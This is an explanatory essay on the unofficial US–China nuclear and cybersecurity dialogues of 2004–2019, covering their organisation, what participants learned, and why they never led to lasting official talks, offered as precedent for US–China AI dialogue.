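# US–China Track II dialogues on nuclear and cyber issues as precedents for AI talks

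## How the two dialogues were set up

From 2004 to 2019, American and Chinese nuclear experts, retired officers and serving officials met once or twice a year to discuss their countries' nuclear weapons. A second series of meetings, on cybersecurity, began in December 2009. Neither series was a negotiation, and no participant could commit a government to anything. But the two governments held no sustained official talks on nuclear strategy in those years and talked only on and off about cybersecurity, so each had to rely heavily on unofficial meetings to find out what the other side thought. Americans and Chinese have also held unofficial exchanges on artificial intelligence since about 2019, and in September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a regular AI dialogue.

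The nuclear series is the Pacific Forum dialogue, named after the Honolulu research institute that ran it for most of its history. The cyber series is the CSIS–CICIR dialogue, named after two think tanks, the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington and the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations in Beijing. Most public accounts of both series come from Americans who organised or attended the meetings. Chinese views in these accounts are second-hand, and the explanations of Chinese motives are their weakest part.

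### Track 1, Track 2 and Track 1.5

Track 1 means official talks between governments. Track 2 (often written Track II) means unofficial talks between academics, analysts and other private experts. Track 1.5 talks are also unofficial, but they include serving diplomats, military officers or other officials, who attend in a private capacity. Santoro and Gromoll use roughly these definitions in *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China* (2020), but acknowledge that people in the field often disagree about them. Santoro helped organise the nuclear rounds at the Pacific Forum, and Gromoll, a retired State Department official, attended many of them.

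By that test, both dialogues were Track 1.5, whatever people called them. Glosny and Twomey (2010), in *U.S.-China Strategic Dialogue Phase V*, describe the nuclear round of May 2010 as "a track II conference" and add in the same sentence that it mixed government and academic participants. Their later reports use nearly the same sentence but change the label to Track 1.5. Harold, Libicki and Cevallos (2016), in the RAND Corporation study *Getting to Yes with China in Cyberspace*, classify the cyber talks as "Track Two" but note that officials joined both delegations in growing numbers, until 1.5 was the better description.

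Officials at a Track 1.5 meeting do not speak for their governments, but they can explain policy from the inside and take back to their offices what they heard first-hand from the other side. Their presence also makes the discussion somewhat cautious. Santoro and Gromoll write that nobody in the nuclear talks imagined they had "carte blanche".

### The nuclear talks

The US government started the Pacific Forum dialogue as an unofficial channel because it knew little about the nuclear side of its relationship with China, and the two countries' officials were not discussing it. The Departments of State and Defense backed the series, and almost all the money came from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which handles threats from weapons of mass destruction for the Pentagon. CSIS ran the dialogue for the first couple of years. The Pacific Forum, then CSIS's autonomous Asia-Pacific arm, took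 over together with the Naval Postgraduate School, a US Navy university in California. The sums were small by defence standards. *U.S.-China Strategic Dialogue, Phase VII Report* (Glosny, Twomey and Jacobs, 2013) gives a project cost of $174,937 for the phase that included the June 2012 round on Maui.

Both Chinese partners had ties to the state. The China Foundation for International and Strategic Studies (CFISS), founded by military officers on leave or in retirement, has ties to the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and co-hosted the Beijing rounds. The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA) has ties to the foreign ministry and, according to Glosny and colleagues, to the PLA. It began co-hosting the Hawaii rounds in 2012, after helping less formally in earlier years. The Americans credited CACDA with bringing in better-placed participants and securing support for certain topics.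 Chinese officials and think tanks close to the military allowed space security onto the agenda for the first time in 2012.

The series is usually dated from April 2004, when the first meeting on the Pacific Forum's own list of reports took place in Beijing. However, according to CSIS's *Conference on U.S.-China Strategic Nuclear Dynamics* (2006), CSIS and CFISS had begun their meetings in January 2000, and the Beijing conference of June 2006 was the third. Wheeler (2014), in *Track 1.5/2 Security Dialogues with China*, traces informal US–China security talks more generally back to the 1990s.

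Further Beijing rounds followed in June 2006 and June 2008, and then roughly every year from November 2009 to August 2017. Parallel meetings took place in Hawaii, on Oahu or Maui, under a slightly different title and with their own numbering (so the "eighth" dialogue may be the Beijing round of November 2013 or the Hawaii round of June 2014). One extra meeting took place in Washington in March 2017. The Cipher Brief's *What the Chinese Think They Know About US Nuclear Strategy* puts the total at 22 meetings. The Beijing rounds were large, with some 80 people in August 2017, including observers and a group of young scholars (Pacific Forum CSIS, 2018). The 2012 Hawaii meeting had eight Chinese participants and about 25 Americans.

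The Chinese side did not hold the Beijing round due in autumn 2018. The Hawaii round of May 2019 was the last, and the American side then suspended the series. Some of the academics met in Beijing that autumn for a purely Track 2 exchange. Santoro (2022) adds in *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues* that much of the funding ended and that only a few virtual meetings took place during the pandemic.

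### The cyber talks

According to Harold and colleagues, Beijing proposed these unofficial talks to a group of prominent Americans in 2009 because it wanted to counter growing US complaints about cyber espionage. They cite no Chinese source for that motive, so it is an American interpretation, but it is plausible and fits what Chinese officials and experts told them in interviews six years later.

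Sources also give different dates for the start of the talks. CSIS (2011), on its page about the fourth meeting, dates the launch to 2010. Harold and colleagues put the first session in Washington in December 2009, and the two institutes' joint statement, reproduced in part in Rosenzweig's *US-China Cyber Dialogue*, refers to six formal meetings "since 2009". The 2009 date is very probably right. The meetings alternated between Beijing in spring or summer and Washington in early winter, so a fourth meeting in May 2011 implies a first in late 2009.

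The American delegation to that fourth meeting, held at CICIR's headquarters, already included people from the Departments of State, Defense and Homeland Security. The Chinese delegation included representatives of the foreign ministry, the PLA, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. By January 2017 the Chinese side also included the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, and the national computer emergency team. *Three Observations on China's Approach to State Action in Cyberspace* (2017), by Sulmeyer and Chang, who took part, also lists the security services as present "via think tank links".

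The eighth round took place in May 2013, and the ninth did not follow until February 2015, in Washington. In between, the two governments opened official cyber talks, which then stopped. The tenth round took place in Beijing in January 2017. Segal (2017), in *An Update on U.S.-China Cybersecurity Relations*, describes another that November, the first since Donald Trump took office.

There is very little public record after that. *James Lewis*, an undated speaker biography from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, uses the present tense to describe Lewis, of CSIS, as leading "a long-running track 2 dialogue" with CICIR. The meetings may have continued without published reports, or the biography may be out of date.

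### One meeting, from agenda to debriefing

The Hawaii round of June 2014 is a good one to follow because *U.S.-China Strategic Dialogue, Phase VIII Report* (Glosny, Twomey and Jacobs, 2014) gives its full timetable.

The organisers began work well before the participants flew to Oahu, settling the panel topics and the list of proposals for the small groups in close coordination with officials on both sides. American officials also had a say in the timing and in the messages they wanted to convey. Sometimes a government added an agenda item itself. In 2016 the US National Security Council asked for a presentation on THAAD, a missile defence system that the United States planned to deploy in South Korea. *Reaching an Inflection Point* (Cossa, Glosserman and Santoro, 2016) explains that China had rebuffed attempts to brief it through official channels.

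Thirteen Chinese participants came to Oahu in 2014, the largest Chinese delegation in the Hawaii series up to that point. They were active and retired senior military officers, foreign and defence ministry officials, think-tank experts and one university scholar. More than 25 Americans attended, including observers from the State Department, the Joint Staff and Strategic Command, which controls US nuclear forces.

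The first day, 9 June, had three panels of an hour and a half to two hours each, on common challenges, nuclear modernisation and crisis management. A fourth panel, on missile defence, opened the second day. In the Hawaii rounds of 2010 and 2012, each panel started with two short presentations (in 2010, one from each country) and left the rest of the time for discussion, because the organisers did not want people reading out vetted papers. This did not always work. In the early years the Chinese delegations arrived with prepared talking points, and discussion of Taiwan became a ritual in which each side stated its position and moved on.

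At the start of every round, the organisers reminded participants that they were speaking in a private capacity and should not be quoted by name. US officials repeated the disclaimer before presenting their papers. The published reports therefore attribute remarks to "one Chinese expert" or "an American participant". Anonymity was only partial, since Cossa and colleagues list all the participants in the 2016 round and name the presenters in each session, but readers can seldom tell who made a particular remark.

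On the second morning in 2014, the participants split into three breakout groups for two hours. Each group discussed three possible confidence-building measures, such as inviting Chinese experts to mock arms control inspections or giving notice of certain missile tests. They covered each measure's purpose, objections from either side, alternatives and next steps. After lunch the groups reported to everyone, aiming to recommend measures the governments might take up officially. The meeting ended with half an hour on "ways forward". In 2010 and 2012 the small groups had instead discussed a dozen or so terms, such as "escalation control" and "first strike", and the organisers had told them not to aim for agreed definitions. Some rounds included a tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through their decisions in an invented crisis. Santoro and Gromoll found that Chinese participants spoke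 more freely in the small groups and the exercises than in the full sessions.

Participants spoke even more freely outside the sessions. Many came back year after year (typically at least half of those at a Hawaii round had attended before), and after three to five years they knew each other well enough to take a colleague aside and ask what a statement in the full session had meant. Chinese participants sometimes answered that a subject was under review or in dispute in Beijing. At Beijing rounds, the Americans could also meet officials who would never have attended a full conference. In June 2006 the American delegation visited an assistant chief of the PLA's general staff and Dai Bingguo, then a deputy foreign minister.

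Afterwards the results went to both governments in briefings that Glosny and colleagues describe as routine. For the 2012 round the American organisers wrote two reports, one for the public and a more detailed one for US government personnel and others with clearance. What happened in Beijing is harder to check, because the public evidence is the Americans' record of what the Chinese co-host told them. The co-host said the dialogues fed into official work through the foreign and defence ministries.

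The cyber rounds had similar rules but left fewer written records. Participants gave up the right to publish details "in exchange for candor", as Sulmeyer and Chang put it, and the published accounts were mostly short posts of general impressions. These meetings also used scenarios, in which the two sides discussed how they would respond to a given cyberattack. In *The Continued Importance of the U.S.-China Cyber Dialogue* (2017), published by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a New York think tank, a CFR participant says earlier reports wrongly called these "war games".

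### Who came from China's missile force

The most valuable participants for the Americans, and the hardest to get, were officers of the Second Artillery, the PLA branch that operated China's land-based nuclear missiles until the Rocket Force succeeded it at the end of 2015. Santoro and Gromoll recall that none took part in the first few rounds. From the late 2000s they sat along the back wall and rarely spoke. Later they moved to the table, and some presented substantial papers. The speakers were retired officers at first, then active-duty ones.

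The change was probably less clear-cut than that. CSIS recorded at the time that the June 2006 conference was the first in which a Second Artillery officer formally took part, and that the officer regularly offered unsolicited comments. That report is more trustworthy on this point than a recollection from 2020, though officers may still have generally kept quiet even if one did not. By November 2011 the pattern had clearly shifted. Pacific Forum CSIS (2019) noted a Second Artillery major general who was "very interactive throughout the dialogue", along with many observers from his service and other military bodies. In 2016 the participant list included a senior colonel from the Rocket Force's command college.

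According to the Carnegie Endowment (2011), the Second Artillery joined such dialogues less readily than China's nuclear weapons laboratories because of differences in expertise, institutional culture and experience of talking to foreigners. Secrecy alone does not explain the slow start, since the laboratories do equally sensitive work.

In May 2019, for the first time in several years, no Rocket Force officer came to Hawaii. Santoro and Gromoll could not find out why. The possible reasons they mention are a protest against US sanctions and, perhaps more likely, trouble with customs and immigration. The Chinese side told them the PLA would return when the dialogue resumed.

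### What each side wanted

The US government openly said it wanted information from the meetings. Its funding agency hoped to improve American "situational awareness of Chinese nuclear strategies and capabilities" and to find misperceptions that could be dangerous in a crisis. It also wanted the meetings to help prepare for official talks. China publishes little about its nuclear forces, so even a guarded remark from a well-placed officer could contain new information.

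According to the American account, Chinese participants looked in almost every session for a sign that the United States would not try to neutralise China's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. They asked the United States to accept mutual vulnerability, meaning that each country could still retaliate after being hit, and to pledge no first use, meaning that it would never use nuclear weapons first. They also preferred to discuss the wider relationship and areas of cooperation such as nuclear security, particularly in the early rounds, when they saw strategic stability and deterrence as Cold War subjects.

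In the cyber talks, the Americans specifically wanted China to stop commercial cyber espionage (hacking to steal business secrets for companies), which they distinguished from spying for national security. They also worried about attacks on power grids and other critical infrastructure, and about misunderstandings that might escalate. The joint statement gives milder goals, such as reducing misperceptions and identifying areas for cooperation. Harold and colleagues concluded from their interviews in Beijing in May 2015 that China saw cyber talks in general mainly as a way to soothe American irritation, and had no well-formed list of things it wanted in return. One interviewee thought cyberspace was among Washington's top five concerns in the relationship but probably not among Beijing's top ten.

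## What the meetings achieved

Participants in both dialogues mainly gained a better understanding of what the other side meant, what it feared and what it was arguing about internally. In the nuclear talks this took years, because the two delegations initially used the same words for different things.

### Learning each other's vocabulary

The word "deterrence" was an early obstacle. American experts used it to mean discouraging an attack by making clear that the response would do the attacker unacceptable harm. To Chinese participants it meant something closer to blackmail or "compellence", the use of force or threats to make someone act against their will. Santoro and Gromoll recall that the Chinese looked alarmed when an American spoke of wanting to "strengthen deterrence". According to Santoro, Chinese experts refused for the same reason to say that China was modernising its nuclear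 forces to strengthen deterrence of the United States. An American could easily have mistaken that refusal for evasion.

"Strategic stability" was harder because the two sides had different concepts in mind. Americans meant a condition in which neither country has reason to use nuclear weapons first in a crisis or to race to build more. Chinese experts applied the term to the whole relationship, including China's place in the world. So when Americans said they wanted strategic stability, the Chinese wondered whether Washington meant to freeze the distribution of power and hold back China's rise. The Chinese later explained that they had not fully understood what President Obama wanted to discuss when he proposed official talks on strategic nuclear weapons.

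Santoro and Gromoll estimate that it took four to five years to reach a common understanding of such basics. That is probably too low, because small groups at the Hawaii rounds were still working through lists of terms in 2010 and 2012, six and eight years after the series began. Santoro also acknowledges that the experts continued to disagree about some of the terms. "Strategic stability" was difficult partly because US officials had used the term widely without ever defining it in an official document.

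A separate dialogue produced a bilingual glossary of nuclear security terms. The Committee on International Security and Arms Control of the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, met Chinese counterparts for years to work on the terms. In 2008 the two groups published the glossary, in English–Chinese and Chinese–English, through publishers in Washington and Beijing. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council later compiled their own nuclear glossary, with China leading the work. Santoro mentions both efforts but does not claim that the first led to the second.

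The Pacific Forum groups never agreed on a definition of strategic stability, but the phrase still became useful. Senior Americans readily conceded in the meetings that mutual vulnerability with China was already an "objective fact". They also explained that no president could say so in public because Congress, voters and allies that rely on American nuclear protection, such as Japan, would not accept it. "Strategic stability with China" was as far as Washington could go. The Chinese kept asking for a public pledge, but seemed somewhat satisfied that the phrase could be read as a tacit admission. In the last few rounds they became more receptive to the American meaning of the term, just as the Trump administration was dropping it.

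### A strike on satellites

One exchange exposed a misunderstanding that could have been disastrous in a war. Chinese participants had reasoned that attacking US satellites would calm a conflict. They believed US forces depended so heavily on satellites, even for non-nuclear operations, that losing them quickly would force the United States to back down.

The Americans immediately objected that such an attack would be highly destabilising and, depending on the circumstances, could even warrant a nuclear response. (Some American satellites also watch for missile launches and carry orders to nuclear forces, so Washington could mistake an attack on them for the start of a nuclear war.) According to Santoro and Gromoll, the Chinese seemed incredulous.

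The Chinese premise that the United States depends on satellites was sound, but the assumption about how American leaders would react to losing them was mistaken. The participants discovered this because someone explained the reasoning to Americans. Both sides then took more interest in how fighting in space or cyberspace might spread to conventional and nuclear forces. They found that neither had a clear idea of what counted as a "strategic" attack, or of whether a country should retaliate in the same domain or a different one. Santoro and Gromoll admit that the dialogue "only scratched the surface" of these questions.

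It is hard to say how much the exchange changed. Santoro and Gromoll do not date it or offer evidence that anyone in the PLA revised a plan. The American answer was also partly a threat, which Washington would want China to believe whether or not it was true, so a Chinese listener had some reason to discount it. But even an officer who only half believed it would have been less confident afterwards that hitting satellites was a safe way to end a war.

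### Debates inside China

From the late 2000s, Chinese participants began to disagree with each other in front of the Americans. These disagreements were some of the most useful information the US side got, because official Chinese documents present a single position.

No first use is the best example. The Chinese delegations consistently said that China would never use nuclear weapons first, but they differed on whether the pledge covered every case. Some Chinese participants thought it could not survive a US campaign to destroy China's nuclear missiles one by one with precise conventional weapons. Some also asked whether it applied to Taiwan, since Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China. The Chinese revealed that Beijing had held a wide-ranging debate about whether the policy could last if China had to absorb strikes on its strategic forces. They gave no details, but said that no first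 use had prevailed.

Some Chinese participants believed that because the United States refused to rule out using nuclear weapons first, it must plan to do so. US delegations repeatedly explained that their doctrine allowed first use without requiring it. Most of the Chinese participants came to accept the distinction, but some did not.

After these discussions, the Americans were still guessing at China's motives. Santoro and Gromoll suggest that China pressed for an American pledge probably because it wanted to keep US nuclear weapons out of a conventional war over Taiwan or Korea. They then propose, as a "much better explanation", that China wanted to weaken US alliances. They cite no Chinese participant in support of either explanation.

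The Chinese participants moved further on verification, the checks that a country is keeping to an arms control agreement. At first they dismissed the American and Soviet experience as Cold War thinking and defended secrecy as a way to protect a small arsenal. One of them compared American requests for openness to a guest asking to look in the bedroom and the closets. Later they wanted to know how inspections worked, and suggested that Chinese representatives might observe US–Russian negotiations.

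In the last few years of the series, several Chinese participants said that China might find "structured verification", meaning checks limited to what a particular agreement covered, easier to accept than general openness. An agreement that included Russia might also be easier to defend in Beijing, because concessions would look less like giving in to American pressure. Santoro and Gromoll think that American arguments may have had some effect on these views. That is possible, but the participants were speaking in a private capacity, and the government still said it would join arms control talks "when conditions are ripe".

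### Invented countries and invented attacks

Chinese participants initially vetoed discussion of nuclear crises. They were convinced that nobody could control a nuclear war once it had started, so they saw little point in studying its stages. The two sides eventually agreed to run tabletop exercises about fictitious countries or other nuclear powers, such as India and Pakistan. Because these exercises left out their own governments, participants could discuss what happens when a country keeps nuclear and conventional missiles together, or how putting nuclear forces on alert might tempt the other side to strike first.

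An exercise about a real neighbour, in which the North Korean regime collapsed, went less smoothly. At a critical point the Chinese team had to say what China would do. It asked what the United States would recommend, and was told that China must speak for China. After the exercise, the Chinese confided that North Korea might find out if they discussed such plans with Americans. But they then gave a fairly specific answer, saying that any US intervention must have limited objectives, as in the 1991 Gulf War, and must not aim at regime change.

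The cyber talks, by contrast, cast the United States and China as themselves. International Business Times' *U.S. And China Hold Secret Cyber War Games* reports that the first scenario discussion took place in Beijing in June 2011 and the second in Washington that December. The June session was probably part of the fourth round of the dialogue, which CSIS dates to 30 and 31 May. According to Popular Science's *Secret Cyber War Games Between U.S. and China* (2012), participants first discussed what they would do if hit by a virus like Stuxnet, the computer worm that had damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant. They then had to say how they would react if they learned that the other country had launched it.

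The "war games" consisted only of discussion. Segal, a regular American participant writing for CFR, notes that the participants also discussed what help and communication each side would expect from other states. Lewis of CSIS, who helped organise the sessions, told the press that the PLA was very hostile and that the Chinese believed the balance of power had shifted in their favour. Neither article includes a Chinese participant's account of the sessions.

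### The joint statement of June 2012

After their sixth formal meeting, in June 2012, CSIS and CICIR published a joint statement, which is unusual for a confidential dialogue. Rosenzweig notes that it has lists headed "Areas of General Agreement" and "Unresolved Areas". *U.S., China Talks Address Cyber-Weapons, Not Cyber-Spying* (Lemos 2012) gives a fuller account of the results, based on a summary of the meeting and an interview with Segal, who attended.

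The two groups agreed that restricting the use of cyber-weapons and cooperating more closely on security would serve both countries, but that both steps faced serious obstacles. Both groups were concerned about supply chains, since each country feared that the other might hide backdoors in equipment it sold. They also saw a need for better communication in a crisis and for ways to reduce the risk of attacks by third parties.

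The meetings produced no agreement on limiting cyber espionage. The Americans wanted China to crack down on the theft of companies' intellectual property. The Chinese wanted the United States to give up some of its control over the internet and to stop militarising cyberspace. Segal expected neither government to make concessions. The two sides therefore agreed only on general interests, and their main demands remained unresolved.

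The two sides disagreed even about the meaning of "security", much as they had about "stability" in the nuclear talks. US officials mainly meant protecting computers and networks. The Chinese term "information security" also covered the threat that the free flow of information might pose to political order at home. China and Russia had built that idea into a code of conduct they circulated at the United Nations, and the Chinese participants were annoyed that Washington had not responded to it. In *U.S. and China in Cyberspace*, Segal paraphrases their complaint as "Isn't there anything in the International Code that you like?"

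The meeting exposed some basic misunderstandings. At least one Chinese analyst seemed to treat everything in American newspapers as the official position of the US government, and cited a report that the State Department had hacked al-Qaeda websites in Yemen, when the department had actually bought advertisements on them. Participants were also unsure how many hotlines connected the two governments. There were at least two, and the Americans considered them practically useless.

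Communication, at least, later improved. In January 2017 the Chinese side reported that an official email channel had handled more than 2,000 incidents, mainly involving counterfeit websites, website flaws and networks of hijacked computers. Segal counted this in favour of both the official and the unofficial talks. The unofficial participants had seen the need in 2012, but government agencies set up the channel, and Segal does not trace it to the dialogue.

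### Nine rounds with little movement

Harold and colleagues reviewed the first nine cyber rounds, from 2009 to 2015, and found more continuity than change. Chinese participants insisted throughout on each state's right to control information within its borders. They also repeatedly raised China's dependence on American technology, with examples including credit card and airline reservation systems housed in the United States and a 2008 Microsoft upgrade that had turned many Chinese screens black. They felt that the United States, being in such a strong position, had no grounds to complain about cyberattacks.

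The Chinese participants also distrusted American claims to know who had carried out an attack, partly because China was not good at working this out itself. Although they understood why commercial cyber espionage upset the Americans, they would not discuss whether it was any less legitimate than spying for national security.

Harold and colleagues noticed few changes, all on the Chinese side. Participants worried less over time that China could not cope with the internet's effects on its society. They came to rarely answer complaints about hacking with complaints about American support for dissident material online. They also stopped suspecting that Cyber Storm, a series of exercises run by the US Department of Homeland Security, was preparing the United States to start a cyberwar. Harold and colleagues do not give a reason for this last change, but the department had people in the American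 delegation by 2011, and they may well have explained what the exercises were for.

People can privately accept a point before they concede it in a meeting. When Harold and colleagues interviewed officials and experts in Beijing in 2015, only one person flatly denied that China hacked foreign companies for commercial gain, though denial was still the government's official line. At the January 2017 round, some Chinese participants showed interest in having a neutral third party attribute cyberattacks, an idea Harold and colleagues had discussed in their study. But Segal found that the talks about the bilateral relationship that month covered little new ground. In November 2017, Segal reported, the Chinese side would still not discuss military cyber operations. When Americans asked about articles in Chinese military journals, they were told that researchers should keep to official documents,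 which contained no guidance on the subject.

### Who gained more

Debate over who benefited has mostly concerned the nuclear talks. Critics say China did better because the Americans disclosed far more than they received in return. Santoro and Gromoll agree that the exchange of information was unequal. They write that the discussions of missile defence were closer to an American monologue, with the Chinese asking for ever more technical detail and deflecting questions about their own programme.

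The Pacific Forum and its partners judged the dialogue a "win-win" because China received more information, but the United States received more significant information. They argued that most of what the Americans disclosed was already public, in documents such as the Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's periodic statement of nuclear policy, while what the Americans learned was much harder to find elsewhere. They considered some Chinese conference papers poor but a few "ground-breaking". Santoro repeated the "win-win" verdict in 2022.

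China gained slightly more than the first half of this argument implies. Chinese participants had many follow-up questions, which they could not have put to a published document. After the 2016 briefing on THAAD, they asked how many batteries South Korea would need and how quickly the system could switch between modes of operation. The questions were specific enough to suggest that they had studied the system closely beforehand. The answers did not reassure them, but they came from Americans who knew the subject.

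The value of what the Americans learned is also difficult to judge. Chinese participants told them that Beijing would not seek nuclear parity with the United States and that fears of a "sprint" to parity were unfounded. They also warned that American missile defences and conventional weapons could force China to build a larger arsenal, and that China, unlike the Soviet Union, could afford one. The Americans had to decide for themselves which statements to believe. In 2021, evidence emerged that China was building more than 100 new missile silos. The warnings turned out to be a better guide than the reassurance about parity, though the silos do not prove that the reassurance was false.

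Santoro and Gromoll had taken part in the dialogue they assessed, and its main funder, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, also sponsored the assessment. Santoro openly says that the verdict matters because sponsors in both countries need to know that neither side gets more than the other if they are to revive the talks. He also says that participants spent most of their time explaining positions and very little looking for solutions. He calls the question of the dialogues' real impact on relations "most certainly unanswerable", and if the impact can't be measured, nobody can show that the two sides benefited equally.

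The American participants learned things about Chinese nuclear thinking that they could hardly have learned elsewhere, and their reports contain enough specific examples to make this convincing. The Chinese participants probably gained too, since they kept coming for fifteen years, but there is no comparable Chinese assessment.

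## Why the talks did not produce lasting official dialogue

The American sponsors of the Pacific Forum dialogue wanted it to lead to official talks on nuclear weapons, but it never did. Official cyber talks began in 2013, but China broke them off within a year, and their successor lapsed after 2017. Serving officials attended both unofficial dialogues, and the hosts were well connected, so the two governments generally knew what the participants had discussed. They mostly had reasons other than lack of information for not acting on it.

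### Summit promises

In *Taking Stock*, Roberts (2020) recalls that Presidents Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin agreed in 1997 to hold a high-level nuclear dialogue, but that China was then reluctant to start it. Roberts, who handled nuclear policy at the Pentagon from 2009 to 2013, edited this review of US–China nuclear dialogue for the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. It includes short chapters with first-hand explanations from two Chinese participants, Yao Yunzhu, a retired PLA major general, and Li Bin, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

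The next attempt came in April 2006, when President George W. Bush received President Hu Jintao in Washington. Santoro and Gromoll write that the summit secured a commitment to nuclear dialogue but nobody honoured it. In Yao's looser account, Bush suggested inviting General Jing Zhiyuan, the commander of China's missile force, to visit the United States and open a dialogue with the head of Strategic Command. If Hu heard only a suggestion, he had less reason to think China had broken a promise.

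In April 2008 the US and Chinese defence ministries held an experts' seminar on nuclear issues at the Pentagon, partly because the Americans had kept asking for one, and agreed to meet again. After the United States decided later that year to sell arms to Taiwan, China suspended military exchanges in general, and the second session never took place. The unofficial rounds usually went ahead with little delay during disputes over Taiwan.

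Hopes for official talks rose again in June 2013, when Barack Obama and Xi Jinping met at Sunnylands, in California, and agreed to pursue a new model of relations between major powers. By then the Obama administration had waited two years for an answer to its invitation to talks on strategic stability. After the summit, many Chinese participants in the Pacific Forum dialogue said they would recommend that Beijing accept the invitation. The organisers were ready to draft an agenda for the official talks, but Beijing continued to refuse.

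The Chinese experts seem to have passed the recommendation for official talks on to their leadership. Roberts writes that the Communist Party rejected the apparently unanimous advice of its own expert community, and Santoro and Gromoll quote a Chinese participant who complained that Beijing "was not listening to us". In Roberts' view, some of the experts wanted to reduce nuclear risks, while others saw official talks as another platform for condemning American weapons programmes.

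The dialogue did not change American policy much either. Roberts, who is otherwise enthusiastic about the meetings, acknowledges that Washington never answered China's question about mutual vulnerability. It also never changed the missile defence assurances that Chinese experts had said they could not believe, or devised an approach to arms control that might attract China. According to Roberts, the participants had identified many mutual misperceptions by 2009 but then found little interest among leaders in correcting them. Roberts blames China's leaders, but the Chinese side was similarly disappointed that its concerns had not changed American policy.

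### China's reasons for refusing

Chinese participants gave several reasons for avoiding official talks. They said that discussing strategic stability made no sense when the two arsenals were so unequal. They also expected American officials to press for details of China's forces and plans, which China was unwilling to give. Santoro reports the reasoning that secrecy is part of deterrence for a country with a small arsenal, because an attacker who doesn't know where all the weapons are can't be sure of destroying them. Participants also said that official talks on the American–Soviet model would be adversarial and would make nuclear weapons the "centerpiece" of relations with the United States, which China did not want.

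Secrecy is the most convincing of these reasons, because the Americans openly hoped that official talks would make China more transparent. The inequality of the arsenals is a better reason to refuse limits than to refuse talks, and Washington was asking for talks. That argument also weakened as China's arsenal grew.

Yao and Li both think that the two governments should talk officially. But Li argues that nuclear dialogue should treat transparency only as a means to stability, and proposes "asymmetrical strategic stability" as the objective. The United States would assure China that it does not intend to undermine China's ability to retaliate, and China would assure the United States that it does not intend to match the number of American weapons. These assurances would have given each side what it had asked for in the unofficial meetings, though neither side could easily have checked the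 other's.

The two sides also disagreed about where trust comes from. The Americans thought that modest cooperation among specialists could build confidence that would gradually reach the leaders. Their Chinese counterparts thought trust had to start with the leaders, and that cooperation without it could backfire. They had an example from the 1990s, when American and Chinese nuclear laboratories ran technical exchanges until a congressional committee accused China of stealing American secrets and the United States ended the programme in 1998.

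Beijing usually answered that it would engage when conditions were ripe. Lewis Dunn, a former US arms control official who contributed to Roberts' volume, writes that the Americans never learned why the time was not ripe or when it would be. Some Chinese experts blamed the Obama administration for failing to define strategic stability precisely. The complaint was fair, since the two delegations had long struggled with the term, but official talks could have started by defining it.

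### The substitution problem

After many American requests for official talks, the Chinese side began to say that such talks were unnecessary because the two countries already had a regular and successful Track 1.5 dialogue. The Americans, who had created the unofficial channel to prepare for an official one, strongly disagreed.

Washington tried to keep some exchanges for official channels. It offered to let China comment while it was preparing the 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, and later offered a detailed official briefing on the unclassified result. China declined both offers. Santoro and Gromoll suppose that Beijing was confident it could get the information elsewhere. They are probably right, since the document was public and Yao lists briefings on American nuclear reviews among the subjects of the Beijing rounds from 2009 onwards.

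The same thing happened with THAAD, but this time the US government undermined its own position. China declined an official technical briefing on the missile defence system, and Cossa and colleagues recorded that the US National Security Council asked for a presentation at the 2016 Track 1.5 round. China got answers to its detailed questions without agreeing to an official meeting. The Americans presumably thought that explaining the system mattered more than insisting on official talks, which is understandable, but it made their warnings about using unofficial talks as a substitute harder to take seriously.

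US officials warned explicitly that they might stop funding or attending the Track 1.5 dialogue if Beijing would not move to Track 1 talks. In 2016 an American participant told the Chinese that "patience is giving way to skepticism". The threat was weak because ending the dialogue would have deprived the United States of its main source of information about Chinese nuclear thinking.

The unofficial talks probably did not keep China from official ones. China was already reluctant in 1997, before the series existed, and its concern about secrecy would have applied in any case. After the Americans ended the series, China did not promptly agree to official talks, and the next known official meeting on nuclear arms control came in November 2023. This evidence is not conclusive, since relations were also much worse by then, but the convenience of Track 1.5 looks more like a late justification than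 the original reason for avoiding official talks.

Santoro still concludes that unofficial talks are of limited use unless they lead to official ones, and points out that decades of contact between American and Russian experts did not keep relations between their governments from collapsing. By contrast, the Chinese experts who reviewed the dialogue with Roberts in September 2020 thought an unrealistic American wish for official talks had hindered an unofficial exchange that was benefiting both countries.

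### The end of the series

In late summer 2018 the Chinese side said it was not ready to hold the Beijing round due that autumn. Yao says China postponed it because of new US sanctions on the PLA department that develops and buys weapons, and on the department's head. But the US announced those sanctions only on 20 September, so either the Chinese notice came at the very end of the summer or the sanctions confirmed a decision that Beijing was already leaning towards.

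Chinese participants also had personal reasons to stay away. Yao and Li both say participants had trouble getting US visas and were harassed at the American border. Yao adds that those who got in faced new security restrictions, and that people became worried about their safety. The American accounts put more weight on the falling seniority of the Chinese delegations. The visa and border problems partly explain that decline, because senior officers had more to lose from mistreatment on arrival.

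The Hawaii round of May 2019 went ahead without the missile force, and China did not commit to a Beijing round that autumn. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which had spent about $5 million on the dialogue over 15 years, gave the Chinese side until March 2020 to reschedule. No date came, and the agency formally ended the series. (This explains why some accounts date the end to 2019 and others to 2020.)

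According to Yao, the Americans gave the Chinese four reasons: the lack of response about a Beijing round, the growth and secrecy of China's arsenal, the failure to bring about official talks, and the declining seniority of Chinese participants. Roberts adds three that concerned Washington more directly: each meeting seemed to yield less that was new, the agency wanted the money for dialogues with allies and partners, and officials felt they had to make good on their threats. The Chinese experts mainly blamed the Trump administration's combative approach. That explains the final collapse better than it explains the loss of momentum, which Roberts traces to well before 2017.

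### Official talks on cybersecurity

The United States pressed China about commercial cyber espionage much more publicly than it pressed for nuclear dialogue. In April 2013 the two governments announced an official working group on cyber issues, which first met in Washington that July. A month before the meeting, Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, began leaking documents about American surveillance, which gave Chinese officials a ready answer to complaints about hacking.

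On 19 May 2014 the US Justice Department announced charges against five PLA officers for hacking American companies. Chinese participants in the unofficial talks had long doubted that Americans could tell who was behind an attack. The indictment addressed these doubts with names and methods, but China denied the accusations and suspended the official cyber working group.

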